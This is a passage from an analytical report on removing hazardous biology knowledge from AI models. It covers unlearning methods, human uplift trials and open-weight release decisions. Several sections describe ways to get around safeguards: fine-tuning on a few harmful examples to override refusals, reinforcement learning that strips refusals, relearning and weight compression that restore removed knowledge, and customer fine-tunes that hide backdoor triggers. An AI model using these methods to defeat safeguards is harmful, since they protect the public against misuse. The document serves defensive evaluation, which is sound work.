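Gradient ascent is the exception to the pattern. It produced one of the lowest biology scores, and relearning restored none of the loss, but the model also dropped to 27% on general questions. The large shift on Wikipedia text distinguishes this collapse from real resistance to relearning. Even a collapsed model may retain some of the targeted knowledge. Gradient ascent also counted as globally destructive on another model, Zephyr-7B, but relearning restored 16.5 points.

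The boundary between the two middle classes is less certain. For both RMU and Adaptive-RMU, the confidence intervals of the forget and adjacent shifts overlap, so their different classes may be due to sampling. The class also describes a particular run rather than the method itself, since RMU was a no-op on the much larger Qwen3-32B and collateral-dominant on Zephyr-7B.

TRIAGE's internal measurements also do not predict which related knowledge a model loses. Across the 12 methods, the gap between the forget and adjacent shifts had almost no correlation (−0.13) with the corresponding gap in accuracy. DPO produced the largest adjacent shift, yet accuracy on adjacent questions fell by only 6.6% of its original value. Ataee and Triantafillou therefore present the classes as a way to pick out models that need more testing.

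### Damage to neighbouring subjects

An average over many subjects can hide the loss of one. The next table applies the formula for R to WMDP and to subjects a developer would want to keep. It uses Ataee and Triantafillou's counts for Llama-3.1-8B, with the ATU model's score as the "before" score. Each entry is the percentage of above-chance performance that the method removed.

| Method | WMDP biology | Virology | College biology | WMDP cybersecurity | Computer security | Other MMLU subjects |
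|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 82 | 15 | 5 | 95 | 42 | 2 |
| Adaptive-RMU | 96 | 77 | 12 | 97 | 88 | 11 |
| NPO | 38 | −2 | 1 | 86 | 42 | 7 |
| DPO | 13 | 0 | 4 | 25 | 21 | 4 |
| Gradient ascent | 101 | 88 | 95 | 92 | 95 | 96 |

Adaptive-RMU removes nearly all the knowledge that WMDP can detect and lowers the average above-chance score on other subjects by about a tenth, so it looks like the best method on those two measures alone. But it also removes most of the model's knowledge of ordinary virology and computer security, which nurses and network administrators need. RMU damages virology knowledge far less here than in Li and colleagues' experiments on Zephyr-7B, but this difference rests on few questions, since MMLU has only 166 on virology and RMU's loss amounts to seven of them.

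When a model loses knowledge adjacent to the removal target, it isn't always clear whether the loss is damage or success. Ataee and Triantafillou say that no question in the adjacent set should depend on information the developer wants to remove, and that only a person can check this. The model must also have scored well above chance before the removal, or an unchanged score means little. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of harmless biology with high-school and college questions, leaving out virology and medical genetics because they overlap too much with WMDP. This avoids counting intended losses as damage, but it leaves untested the subjects where a filter is most likely to remove too much.

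### Refusal, collapse and ignorance

On a four-option multiple-choice test scored from a model's written answers, a model that knows every answer but refuses three-quarters of the questions scores 25%. A model that always writes "C" and a model that guesses because it has never encountered the subject also score 25% on average. Other results can distinguish these models.

| Reason for the low score | Results that point to it |
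|---|---|
| Refusal | The written answers decline, but the score from letter probabilities stays high |
| Collapse | Scores on unrelated subjects also fall to about 25%, or one letter wins almost every time |
| Scrambled knowledge | The model writes nonsense on this subject only, and brief retraining restores the score |
| Ignorance | The model writes fluent wrong answers, and retraining restores the score slowly |

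Including the answer in the prompt helps to distinguish the last two. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. Filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, as a capable model that lacked the knowledge would. Models with circuit breaking still failed, which suggests that the safeguard blocks the use of such information wherever it comes from. This is an advantage for a hosted model that can search the web, but it also means that a low score without the abstract is poor evidence that a model with circuit breaking lacks the knowledge.

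Another check is to compress the model by storing each weight with fewer bits, which alters the weights without adding information about the subject. Fan and colleagues did this to a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books with NPO. Its score on questions about the books rose from 2.1 to 30.3. Much of the knowledge must therefore have remained after unlearning. After the same compression, a model treated with RMU dropped from 24.4 to 8.2 on the books, but its score on the material it was supposed to keep also fell, from 59.6 to 25.8. Its lower score on the books is therefore not good evidence of better unlearning.

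Recovering answers with a check of this kind proves that the model had retained them, but finding nothing is weaker evidence that they are gone. Compression left the NPO model's WMDP score at 28%. Li and colleagues' probes found almost no trace of the answers in RMU models, but brief retraining has since restored most of what those models had lost.

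## Measuring whether people get less help

A knowledge test measures what a model knows, but developers remove hazardous knowledge to change what people can do. People may find in a textbook what the model doesn't tell them, or be unable to use a correct answer it gives them. Measuring how often either happens requires a study of people.

### Two comparisons

Uplift is a difference between success rates with and without a model. Let p_web be the share of people who complete a task with the internet alone, p_model the share who complete it with the internet and an unprotected model, and p_safe the share who complete it with the internet and the same model after a safeguard. Then:

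- uplift from the unprotected model = p_model − p_web
- uplift that remains after the safeguard = p_safe − p_web
- help that the safeguard removes = p_model − p_safe

Suppose researchers ask novices to open a lock, and 10% succeed with the internet alone, 30% with the model, and 15% with a copy of the model that has unlearned lockpicking. The model's uplift is 20 percentage points, and unlearning removes 15 of them, or three quarters. Many studies instead report the ratio of the success rate with a model to the rate with the internet alone, which here would be 3 for the original model and 1.5 for the unlearned one.

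Comparing people's success rates with the original model and with the internet shows whether the model gives any extra help to remove, and comparing the original model with the safeguarded one shows whether the safeguard removes it. A study that compares only the safeguarded model with the internet can mislead. If 10% of people succeed with an unlearned model and 10% succeed with the internet, unlearning may have removed all of the original model's extra help, or the original model may never have given any.

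Participants also need the same access as the attacker in the threat model. Otherwise the study measures protection against people who give up at the first refusal. For a hosted model, participants should be free to try jailbreaks. For an open-weight model, they should be able to use a copy already fine-tuned to restore the knowledge.

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers choose at random who gets the model, because people who opted to use it might already be more skilled or more determined than the rest.

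### The Active Site trial

The largest public trial of this kind in a laboratory took place in summer 2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured p_model − p_web and did not test a safeguard.

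Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody carried out the whole process. They gave participants goals but no instructions, and allowed unlimited attempts. The staff assessing the samples did not know which group each came from.

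The team registered completion of the three core tasks as its main outcome before the trial began. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

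Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall but was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner.

Few people finished the harder tasks, so Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value under the statistical model, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability of any benefit was 85.5%. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the registered analysis.

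The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The model group was ahead on every step except the final step of molecular cloning, in which participants assembled pieces of DNA. Getting further through a task could lead to success with more time, but in this trial it mostly did not.

### How many people a trial needs

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates. They expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks, based on pilot simulations. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. Subject experts and forecasters with good track records had predicted 12% and 27%.

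When success is rare, a trial needs many more people. A standard formula for the number in each group is

n = (z_α + z_β)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The value z_α sets the risk of a false alarm, and z_β sets the chance of detecting a real difference. For the usual choices, a two-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of detection, they are 1.96 and 0.84, and the first factor is 7.85.

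To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%:

- the variation is 0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868 = 0.176
- the squared difference is 0.066² = 0.00436
- n = 7.85 × 0.176 / 0.00436, or about 318

A trial would therefore need roughly 300 people per group, about four times as many as Active Site had. This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' estimate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%.

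Testing a safeguard takes even more people, because a partly effective safeguard changes the success rate by less than the model does. If a model doubles the success rate to 13.2% and unlearning removes half of the gain, the rate falls to 9.9%. By the same formula, detecting that fall would take about 1,470 people per group.

A study with an easier task needs fewer people. About 200 per group would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one in cell culture. But growing ordinary cells is a long way from causing harm, so the result would be weaker evidence about the threat.

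The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to a co-author writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The co-author considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, because most costs are fixed and adding another model is simple once participants are in place. A group using a safeguarded model could share the laboratory and assessors but would still need its own participants.

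### A study on computers

Another study from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, found a much larger effect. The researchers, who are not the team that developed NPO, worked mainly at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation. They gave biology novices eight sets of questions and computer exercises, with up to 13 hours for the longest.

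Ten people, mostly from the arts and social sciences, answered the questions in six of the sets, switching between using models and using the internet alone. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, did the longer programming and design exercises, usually one each and in a single condition. Only one or two people answered each question in those six sets, so the results depend heavily on those ten people.

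Access to models raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.4-fold increase. The study describes this as 4.16 times the accuracy (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which is the number of successes per failure with model access divided by the same number without it.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. Expert virologists scored 22.2% without models, but they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to 90.

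Models working alone often scored higher than novices using models. On a test of molecular biology methods, a model alone scored 49.2%, compared with 25.3% for novices using models. Assisted novices did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, scoring 27.8% to the best model's 21.1%. But a few participants had found some of those questions posted online, and the team stopped collecting answers early.

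In one exercise, the models gave no measurable help. The internet group scored 58.2% and the model group scored 53.4%. Everyone received the published paper describing the central method, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that it already supplied most of what a model could add. The result is uncertain because part of the instructions was also missing and some models refused. Still, it illustrates that uplift depends on what the comparison group has. A trial that gives the comparison group only a search engine may overstate how much a model would help an attacker who already has the right papers.

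### What the 89.6% figure measures

The models in this study had their ordinary safeguards, and the abstract states that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite them. The main text says only that 89.6% gave "no indication of difficulty" in overcoming safeguards, based on an automated reading of what they wrote, so someone who never mentioned safeguards could count as having had no trouble with them.

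The figure suggests that refusals rarely interfered with these tasks. But the study had no group using the same models without safeguards, so it can't show how much help the safeguards removed. Many of the questions were ordinary laboratory problems, which a developer might want its model to answer. The models date from 2025, before newer classifiers began blocking most professional biology on some models.

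Zhang and colleagues suggest that misleading answers may deter people more than refusals, because a user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. *Fool's Gold* applies the same idea to open-weight models. Participants in the Zhang study were overconfident. Those with access to models were right about 45% of the time when they were completely sure of an answer.

### Why the two studies differ

Both studies used models from mid-2025, so the models' age explains little of the difference. The tasks explain more. On a written test, a novice can copy a model's answer without understanding it, and about 80% of the assisted novices in the Zhang study got direct answers to key questions this way. In a laboratory, the novice has to act on the answer. Both groups at Active Site rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show how to perform the physical steps.

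Mistakes also matter more in a long task than on a test of separate questions, because a mistake early in a laboratory procedure can spoil every later step. Novices are less able to notice such mistakes. In its September 2026 tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward.

The comparison groups differed as well. Half of Active Site's participants studied a biological science, and the internet group had eight weeks to learn. Both factors would tend to reduce the model's advantage.

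The results also conflict less than they appear to from the headline numbers. With a baseline accuracy of 5%, the Zhang study's interval is equivalent to accuracy being multiplied by about 2.4 to 5.3. Active Site's interval for a typical laboratory task extends up to 2.62, so the two overlap slightly.

Researchers disagree about how much of the low success rate at Active Site came from a lack of hands-on skill. In November 2026, a team from SecureBio and the research institute RAND re-examined the molecular cloning task. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a co-author, 2026) analyzes what the model group asked the models and wrote in their laboratory notebooks. Before any hands-on work, participants had to choose materials and a method, which they could do on a computer.

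| Stage of the task | People in the model group |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

The original analysis counted 56 people as requesting the right materials. Of these, 12 (21%) succeeded, so laboratory work seemed to be the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several sets of materials and then used the wrong ones. Among the 29 who both requested and used the right materials, 41% succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that bad advice from the models was part of the problem.

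Their counts cover only people with models, so they don't give a new estimate of uplift. The 29 who chose correctly may also have been more capable than the others, in which case better advice would help the rest less than the 41% suggests. The team reports that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. It thinks future trials could find more uplift, but it tested the newer models' advice, not what novices could do with it.

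Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) challenge the idea that inexperience is a strong barrier in another SecureBio article, *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They distinguish routine laboratory skills, which people can learn in weeks or months, from expert judgement, such as diagnosing an unfamiliar failure, which takes years. The cell culture results support them on routine skills, since more than half of the internet group succeeded without a teacher. But only nine of 153 people completed all three core tasks, so learning one skill in a few weeks is much easier than learning several and getting them all right.

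### Trials by AI developers

Developers have published few trials of their own. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, lists only one in *Human uplift trials*, its July 2025 tally of seven developers. In that trial, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use Claude with its safeguards removed.

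Anthropic has run more trials since then and describes them in system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. The trials are small, and participants write documents instead of doing laboratory work. In the April 2026 trial for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to write a protocol for a difficult virology task. Graders checked for 18 possible errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

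| Group | People | Average number of critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, safeguards removed | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |

The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than six biologists who had only the internet, but nobody wrote a complete protocol. People using Opus 4.6 made more errors on average than an earlier group using the older Opus 4.5. This could be due to chance or to the earlier group having four days instead of three. With groups this small, a difference of one error is weak evidence that one model helps more than another.

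In June 2026, Anthropic compared seven chemists who had Claude Mythos 5 with three who had only the internet, and reported significant uplift. In a separate exercise, five teams used the model to plan a biological catastrophe, and none produced a plan without critical gaps. Because the participants had doctorates or worked in teams with several kinds of expertise, these results provide little evidence about novices, just as the Active Site results provide little evidence about experts.

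Some evidence in the system cards comes from opinions about what people could have done without the model. In a harmless exercise on protecting crops, graders estimated that work completed in 16 hours with Mythos 5 would have taken 40 to 95 working days without it. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, seven of nine participants said they could not have completed it without the model. Neither exercise had a comparison group working without the model.

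Active Site's surveys are a reason to treat such opinions carefully. Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while people who had a model became less convinced that it helped.

### No trial of a removal method

As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have compared people using a model with people using the same model after unlearning, data filtering or any other removal method. No laboratory trial of similar size to Active Site's appears to have been published since that one. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it was supporting longer studies of laboratory skills, but it has not announced results.

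Nobody has measured how much any removal method reduces the help people get. Active Site tested people using unprotected models, while Zhang and colleagues tested people using models with ordinary safeguards. Subtracting one result from the other would not provide this measurement, because the studies used different people and tasks.

The filtered and unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* models suit a trial of filtering because they differ only in their training data, but they are small and know little biology. Even the unfiltered one might not give measurable uplift, in which case a trial would find no difference whether or not the filter worked. Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are far more capable, but both have the same knowledge, so comparing them would test Anthropic's classifiers and access rules instead of knowledge removal.

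Trials are also slow compared with AI development. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. The co-author who wrote for METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using cheaper tests in between. This approach suits hosted models, because a developer can tighten the safeguards if a trial finds more uplift than expected, but not releases that the developer can't reverse, such as open weights.

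### What a lower WMDP score implies

A fall in a model's WMDP score means less uplift only if the model was already helping people and that help came from the knowledge it lost. People must also be unable to get that knowledge elsewhere or restore it to the model.

High scores don't guarantee that a model is helping people. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the Active Site trial, had outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, but the trial found no significant effect on the main outcome. The trial was too small to show how much the models helped, so it's unclear whether a removal method that lowered such a model's scores would reduce that help a lot or hardly at all.

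The knowledge removed may also have little to do with the help people got. The clearest benefit at Active Site was in cell culture, a routine technique in medical research. Removal methods aim to preserve such ordinary biology, so a model could drop to 25% on WMDP and still help just as much with cell culture.

Points on a test don't convert into uplift at a fixed rate. For example, if novices pass the three independent stages of a burglary 55%, 30% and 40% of the time, they pass all three 6.6% of the time (0.55 × 0.30 × 0.40). A model that raises the second stage from 30% to 60% doubles the overall rate to 13.2%. Unlearning everything the model knows about the first stage may sharply lower its test score without changing this uplift, while removing a few facts that matter at the second stage may eliminate the uplift and barely change the score.

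Filtered models can still use knowledge supplied in the prompt, so someone who finds the right paper could have the model explain it. However, a novice may not know which paper to look for.

A low score can still be useful evidence. According to METR, developers used to cite biology tests to help rule out danger because models did worse than experts. That argument no longer works for leading models, which beat experts on most of these tests. A removal method could make it work again by reducing a model's knowledge to well below an expert's. But the model must really lack the knowledge, and its score must stay low under the attacks in the threat model. RMU's scores don't stay low when an attacker tampers with the weights.

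### Ranking the measures

The table ranks common measures by how directly they measure uplift, from most to least direct. Each measure is more informative about a safeguard when researchers use it to compare the same model with and without that safeguard.

| Measure | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People's success at a realistic task with the internet, the original model or the safeguarded model | None published | Differences between the harmless test task and a real attack |
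| 2. People's success at a laboratory task with the internet or an unprotected model | Hong and colleagues' core tasks | The effect of a safeguard |
| 3. People's progress through the steps of a laboratory task | Hong and colleagues' 22 steps | Whether progress leads to success |
| 4. People's written plans or answers, with and without a model | Zhang and colleagues; Anthropic's protocol trial | Whether they could carry out the work |
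| 5. Experts' ratings of how much a model helped | Anthropic's scale from 0 to 4 | A comparison group |
| 6. Quality of the model's written answers after an attack | AISI's tests of jailbroken models | Whether people can obtain and use the answers |
| 7. WMDP score after an attack | Che and colleagues' tampering tests | Anything beyond choosing the right answer |
| 8. WMDP score before an attack | Li and colleagues' results for RMU | Knowledge that the model still has but doesn't show |
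| 9. Changes in weights or activations | TRIAGE | The answers themselves |

Expert ratings rank above tests of the model's answers because the experts work with the model over a long task, but the ratings vary widely between experts. When three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1, two judged it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0, meaning no useful information beyond a textbook or a simple web search.

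A more direct measure of uplift can be less precise. Anthropic's comparison of a group of seven chemists with a group of three is more direct evidence about uplift than a WMDP score, but one unusually good or bad chemist could change the result. A WMDP score averages over more than a thousand questions in biology alone, so researchers can reliably measure a drop of a few points without knowing whether the drop makes any difference to a person using the model.

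## Choosing safeguards for a given release

Without trials that measure uplift directly, a developer has to choose safeguards based on indirect evidence, such as attacks on models, relearning tests and knowledge tests. The table shows what this evidence supports in each of the four standard cases. Each verdict applies to a method used alone and is listed with the kind of evidence behind it.

| Method | Prompt-only users | Fine-tuning customers | Holders of weights | Data claimants |
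|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Partial: expert testers find jailbreaks in minutes to hours | Weak: fine-tuning on ten harmful examples overrode many refusals | Almost none: further training cut refusals to near 0% | None: the record stays in the model |
| Classifiers and account monitoring | Strong: 1,736 hours of human attacks found one serious flaw | Promising: an auditing agent detected harmful jobs in a test built on eight attacks | None: they don't come with the download | Partial: a filter can block the record but doesn't delete it |
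| Retraining without the record, or exact unlearning | Strong for that record, by definition, but the model may infer the fact | Strong, unless the customer's data contain the record | Strong: the weights hold no trace to recover | Strong, by definition |
| Approximate unlearning of a record | Partial: recall falls on benchmarks, but methods struggle with reworded questions | Weak: relearning tests restored most of the content | Weak: relearning tests, and compression of the weights, restored much of it | Uncertain: scores differ from a retrained model's |
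| RMU and circuit breaking | Good: prompt attacks recovered 2 to 8 points on WMDP | Unknown: nobody has tested reapplying them after a customer's job | Weak: 16 steps of retraining restored most of the lost score | None: they target subjects, not records |
| Pretraining data filtering | Good in small models: WMDP scores near chance with options hidden | Good for text, judging by retraining tests on open weights | Text: slow recovery in some retraining tests, fast in others. Proteins: full recovery for under $80 | Only before training, and only if the filter finds every copy |
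| Training to resist fine-tuning | Not its purpose | Some help against accidents: weak attacks did less harm, but by very different amounts on two models | A short delay: 66 retraining steps instead of 10 for one of the best defences | None |

Two entries with the same verdict can rest on very different evidence. People attacked Anthropic's classifiers on full-size commercial models, whereas most results for RMU, circuit breaking and filtering come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

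### When the knowledge comes from outside

The table mostly concerns knowledge in the model's weights. But a user can paste a paper into the prompt or connect the model to a search tool that finds one. In their open-book test, O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant biology abstract in the prompt. Filtered models answered well, but filtered models with circuit breaking did not.

The researchers then both fine-tuned the models and gave them the abstracts. None of the defences they tested held, probably because fine-tuning undid the circuit breaking and the abstracts supplied the facts that the filter had kept out.

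Filtering and circuit breaking also complement each other against attacks that supply no hazardous text. Circuit breaking protected a model better than filtering when the prompt began with 16 solved questions of the same kind, but filtering did better on average against prompts that a program had optimised. A model with both defences resisted the solved-question attack, and it resisted tampering with its activations better than a model with only one. Circuit breaking added little or nothing to the filter's protection against fine-tuning. The combination therefore suits a hosted model with a search tool better than an open-weight release, where users can fine-tune the circuit breaking away.

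*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) had already argued that no removal method can solve this problem alone. Suppose a developer wants a model that can't reason about tigers. The model has learned to identify a cat by its ears, eyes and tail, a tiger as a big striped cat, and a zebra as big, striped and galloping. The developer can remove "tiger" completely, but must keep "big" and "striped" to preserve the concept of a zebra. A user can then describe a big striped cat, give it any name, and ask questions about it.

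In their notation, M is the original model, X̂ is the unwanted knowledge, and M̂ is the model after unlearning. With the right context in the prompt,

M̂(prompt + X̂) ≈ M(X̂).

"UnUnlearning: Unlearning is not sufficient for content regulation in advanced generative AI" describes how a model can regain removed knowledge from its prompt, which it calls "ununlearning". This can happen even with exact unlearning, because a model that never saw the word "tiger" in training can still learn it from the prompt. The paper concludes that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs, although these filters will probably have limits too.

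Shumailov and colleagues make this case with examples and report no experiment. The open-book results support it for filtering. Circuit breaking is a partial exception because it stopped models from using supplied text until someone fine-tuned them. The argument doesn't apply to deletion requests, which the paper explicitly excludes. A stranger who pastes the woman's address into a prompt learns nothing new about her when the model repeats it.

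O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model probably offers limited uplift to someone with a search tool, because that person could use the tool without the model. This argument is convincing when the hard part is finding the text, but less convincing when it is understanding a paper or combining twenty of them, because a novice may find the right papers and still need the model to explain them. The human trials offer little guidance on this, though models gave no measurable help in one computer exercise where everyone had the key paper.

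The reply also assumes that a person does the searching. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents may increasingly be able to approximate restricted biological tools from public papers, data and software. Agents may also help users restore capabilities that a developer filtered out. An agent that finds, reads and applies the literature helps a novice much more than a search engine does.

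For a hosted model, the ability to use supplied text can be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could filter its model and keep the restricted knowledge in a separate database, which the model could consult only when working for trusted users. One model could then serve both the vaccine researcher and the public, and someone who stole the weights would not get the database. The open-book test supports this only in part, because the model always received the right abstract. With a real database, the model would have to find the right documents among thousands and combine their contents.

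### A hosted model that offers fine-tuning

Consider a company that serves a general-purpose model and lets customers fine-tune copies on their own examples. It keeps all the weights, so it has to deal with people who send prompts, customers who supply training examples, and claimants.

Refusals are not enough when users can fine-tune the model. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples overrode many of the refusals in two models. The fine-tuning cost $0.20 on OpenAI's service. The models then complied with many kinds of harmful request that the examples had not covered, including requests for malware. A provider therefore can't preserve a model's refusals on a subject just by keeping that subject out of the data users upload.

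Screening the customer's training data and testing the fine-tuned model both help, but Egler and colleagues warn that a model can pass those tests and still misbehave when a prompt contains a trigger known only to the customer. The provider therefore also needs safeguards that work while the customer is using the model, such as separate input and output classifiers, which the customer's training doesn't change. A linear probe may be less dependable because it reads the model's internal activity, which fine-tuning alters.

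One working safeguard can hide the failure of another, as SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) illustrates. SecureBio tested OpenAI's model with different combinations of safeguards before its release in November. With full production safeguards, the model refused every request in a test about evading biosecurity screening. With the biological classifiers off, an early version rarely refused, although previous OpenAI models had refused in that condition. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request with the classifiers off.

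Testing only the full system would have missed the problem. The provider of a fine-tuning service also needs evidence about the opposite failure, in which a customer has trained away the refusals and only the classifiers remain.

The provider can make business customers responsible for some of the account monitoring. OpenAI warns that a customer's whole organisation can lose access if its users repeatedly commit violations. Privacy commitments limit how much a provider can investigate later. Microsoft, for example, evaluates fine-tuned models in private workspaces, does not store the training data for that purpose, and records only whether the customer may deploy the model.

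Removing knowledge plays a smaller part in this case, because reapplying RMU after every job is untested and might damage the skill a customer paid for. Data filtering would require customers to supply the missing knowledge themselves, but it would also make the model less useful to biologists unless the provider gave them another source, such as a restricted database.

A claimant needs a different remedy, depending on where her record entered the model. If it was in a customer's fine-tuning data, the customer can delete the tuned copy and repeat the fine-tuning without the record. This removes the record exactly and usually costs little. If it was in the pretraining data, the provider can block it in outputs immediately and leave it out of the next model it trains. In the meantime, the current model still contains the record, and it is unsettled whether Article 17 permits this.

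### An open-weight language model

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses its classifiers and account monitoring. Refusals remain, but they were often already weak. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models from ten developers. The most cautious model refused almost all of the dangerous biology questions, but the best open-weight model refused fewer than half.

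The release decision therefore depends mainly on what the model can do once someone has removed its safeguards. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) call the difference in dangerous capability between a model with and without its safeguards the "safety gap", and they published a toolkit for measuring it. In their gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues removed the model's safeguards and also trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

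To remove the refusals, the researchers used reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and general ability held up. For biology, they continued training the model with access to a web browser and a mix of public and internal datasets. The mix included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, so WMDP could no longer serve as a test. For cybersecurity, they trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which are puzzles about breaking into software.

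OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the study's two questions, one absolute and one relative: whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach OpenAI's "High" level of risk, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

To answer the absolute question, the team compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged below High. In biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the others. On four outside tests by SecureBio, the two were about equal on average. In cybersecurity, gpt-oss never significantly beat o3, and neither model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in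 either field.

Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three other open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, and on SecureBio's tests it averaged about 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. On most tests, at least one other open model scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss without the extra training or a browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

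The team did not fine-tune the rival models, so it underestimated what an attacker could get from them and probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. That makes the relative answer more reassuring. The absolute answer is less certain, because a real attacker might have more data or better tools. Wallace and colleagues also say that further pretraining, for example on the documents OpenAI had filtered out, might have added more capability.

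The study also included a rare test of data curation in a large commercial model. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in pretraining gpt-oss, but not o4-mini, a hosted model with similar general ability. After the same training to reduce refusals, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as expected from its general ability, so halving the data had no visible effect. This result provides little evidence about strict filtering, which tries to remove every relevant document.

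In July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters. According to *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026), the company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access and carried out a worst-case fine-tuning study. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that from existing open-weight models. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, or its ease of customisation, would make harmful capabilities easier to use.

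Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives exact scores for refusals but only a verbal description of the tests run with refusals suppressed. Readers can't see how capable the model was without refusals, which matters more for this threat model. The card also recommends adding outside filters such as Llama Guard. These can protect users of products built on Inkling, but an attacker who runs the model privately will leave them out.

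For a release of this kind, strict pretraining filtering has the best evidence of resisting retraining, though that evidence comes from small models and varies with the attack. Refusal training and circuit breaking still help against misuse by people who use the model as published. If the model is dangerous without its safeguards, no method in the table gives good grounds for publishing the weights. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes intermediate stages, including monitored access through the developer's service, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders.

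### Comparing a release with models already available

OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab both relied partly on comparisons with existing open models. This reasoning is sound for a single release, because withholding a model prevents little harm if an attacker can already download an equally capable one.

The comparison works less well when every developer relies on it. Let B be the best dangerous-capability score among existing open models, C the score of a new model after worst-case fine-tuning, and ε the largest increase a developer considers marginal. The developer publishes if

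C − B ≤ ε.

If C is higher than B, the new model becomes the baseline for the next developer, so n releases can raise the best score by as much as n · ε. Suppose B starts at 40, developers treat a 3-point increase as marginal, and a score of 70 would mean serious danger. Ten releases that each pass could take open models from 40 to 70.

Wallace and colleagues warn about this pattern and say developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. Noisy tests make the problem worse. Some of their tests had confidence intervals several percentage points wide, so a real increase of 3 points could look like no increase.

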